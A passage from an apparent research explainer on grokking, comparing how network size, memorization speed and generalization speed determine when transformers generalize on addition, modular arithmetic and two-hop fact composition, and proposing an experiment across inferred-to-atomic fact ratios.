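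Huang, Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to fact composition, in which they trained networks on addition and an unrelated memorization task at the same time. Test accuracy on addition stayed near zero until the network was about 1,570 times as large as addition alone required. Fact composition also combines memorization with a general procedure, but the procedure uses the memorized facts. Learning that Anna's boss is Maria takes up capacity but also helps the network answer two-hop queries. Ye and colleagues found that their network generalized sooner when they added atomic facts. Fact composition therefore probably requires a smaller increase in network size than the addition experiment did.

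*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) compares speeds instead of weight norms. For each network size, it measures how many epochs a transformer takes to generalize on modular arithmetic and how many it takes to memorize random answers with the same amount of information. Small networks memorize slowly, so they can learn the rule first and generalize without a delay. The size at which the two times are equal roughly predicts where grokking begins, with a consistent error. Some networks generalized without a delay even though they had enough estimated capacity to memorize everything, so capacity alone can't determine the boundary Huang, Hu and colleagues drew.

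This approach would suit facts because it requires no knowledge of the circuits. Researchers could measure how long networks of several sizes take to fit two-hop queries with shuffled answers, and how long they take to master Test-II. They would need to repeat this at several inferred-to-atomic ratios, since a higher ratio gives the network both more to memorize and more evidence for the general method. If the two times crossed at the same sizes and ratios where the delay disappeared, the relative speeds of memorizing and generalizing could explain why a ratio of 18 removes the delay. Researchers would then need efficiency only to explain why the network later loses memorized answers, if it does.
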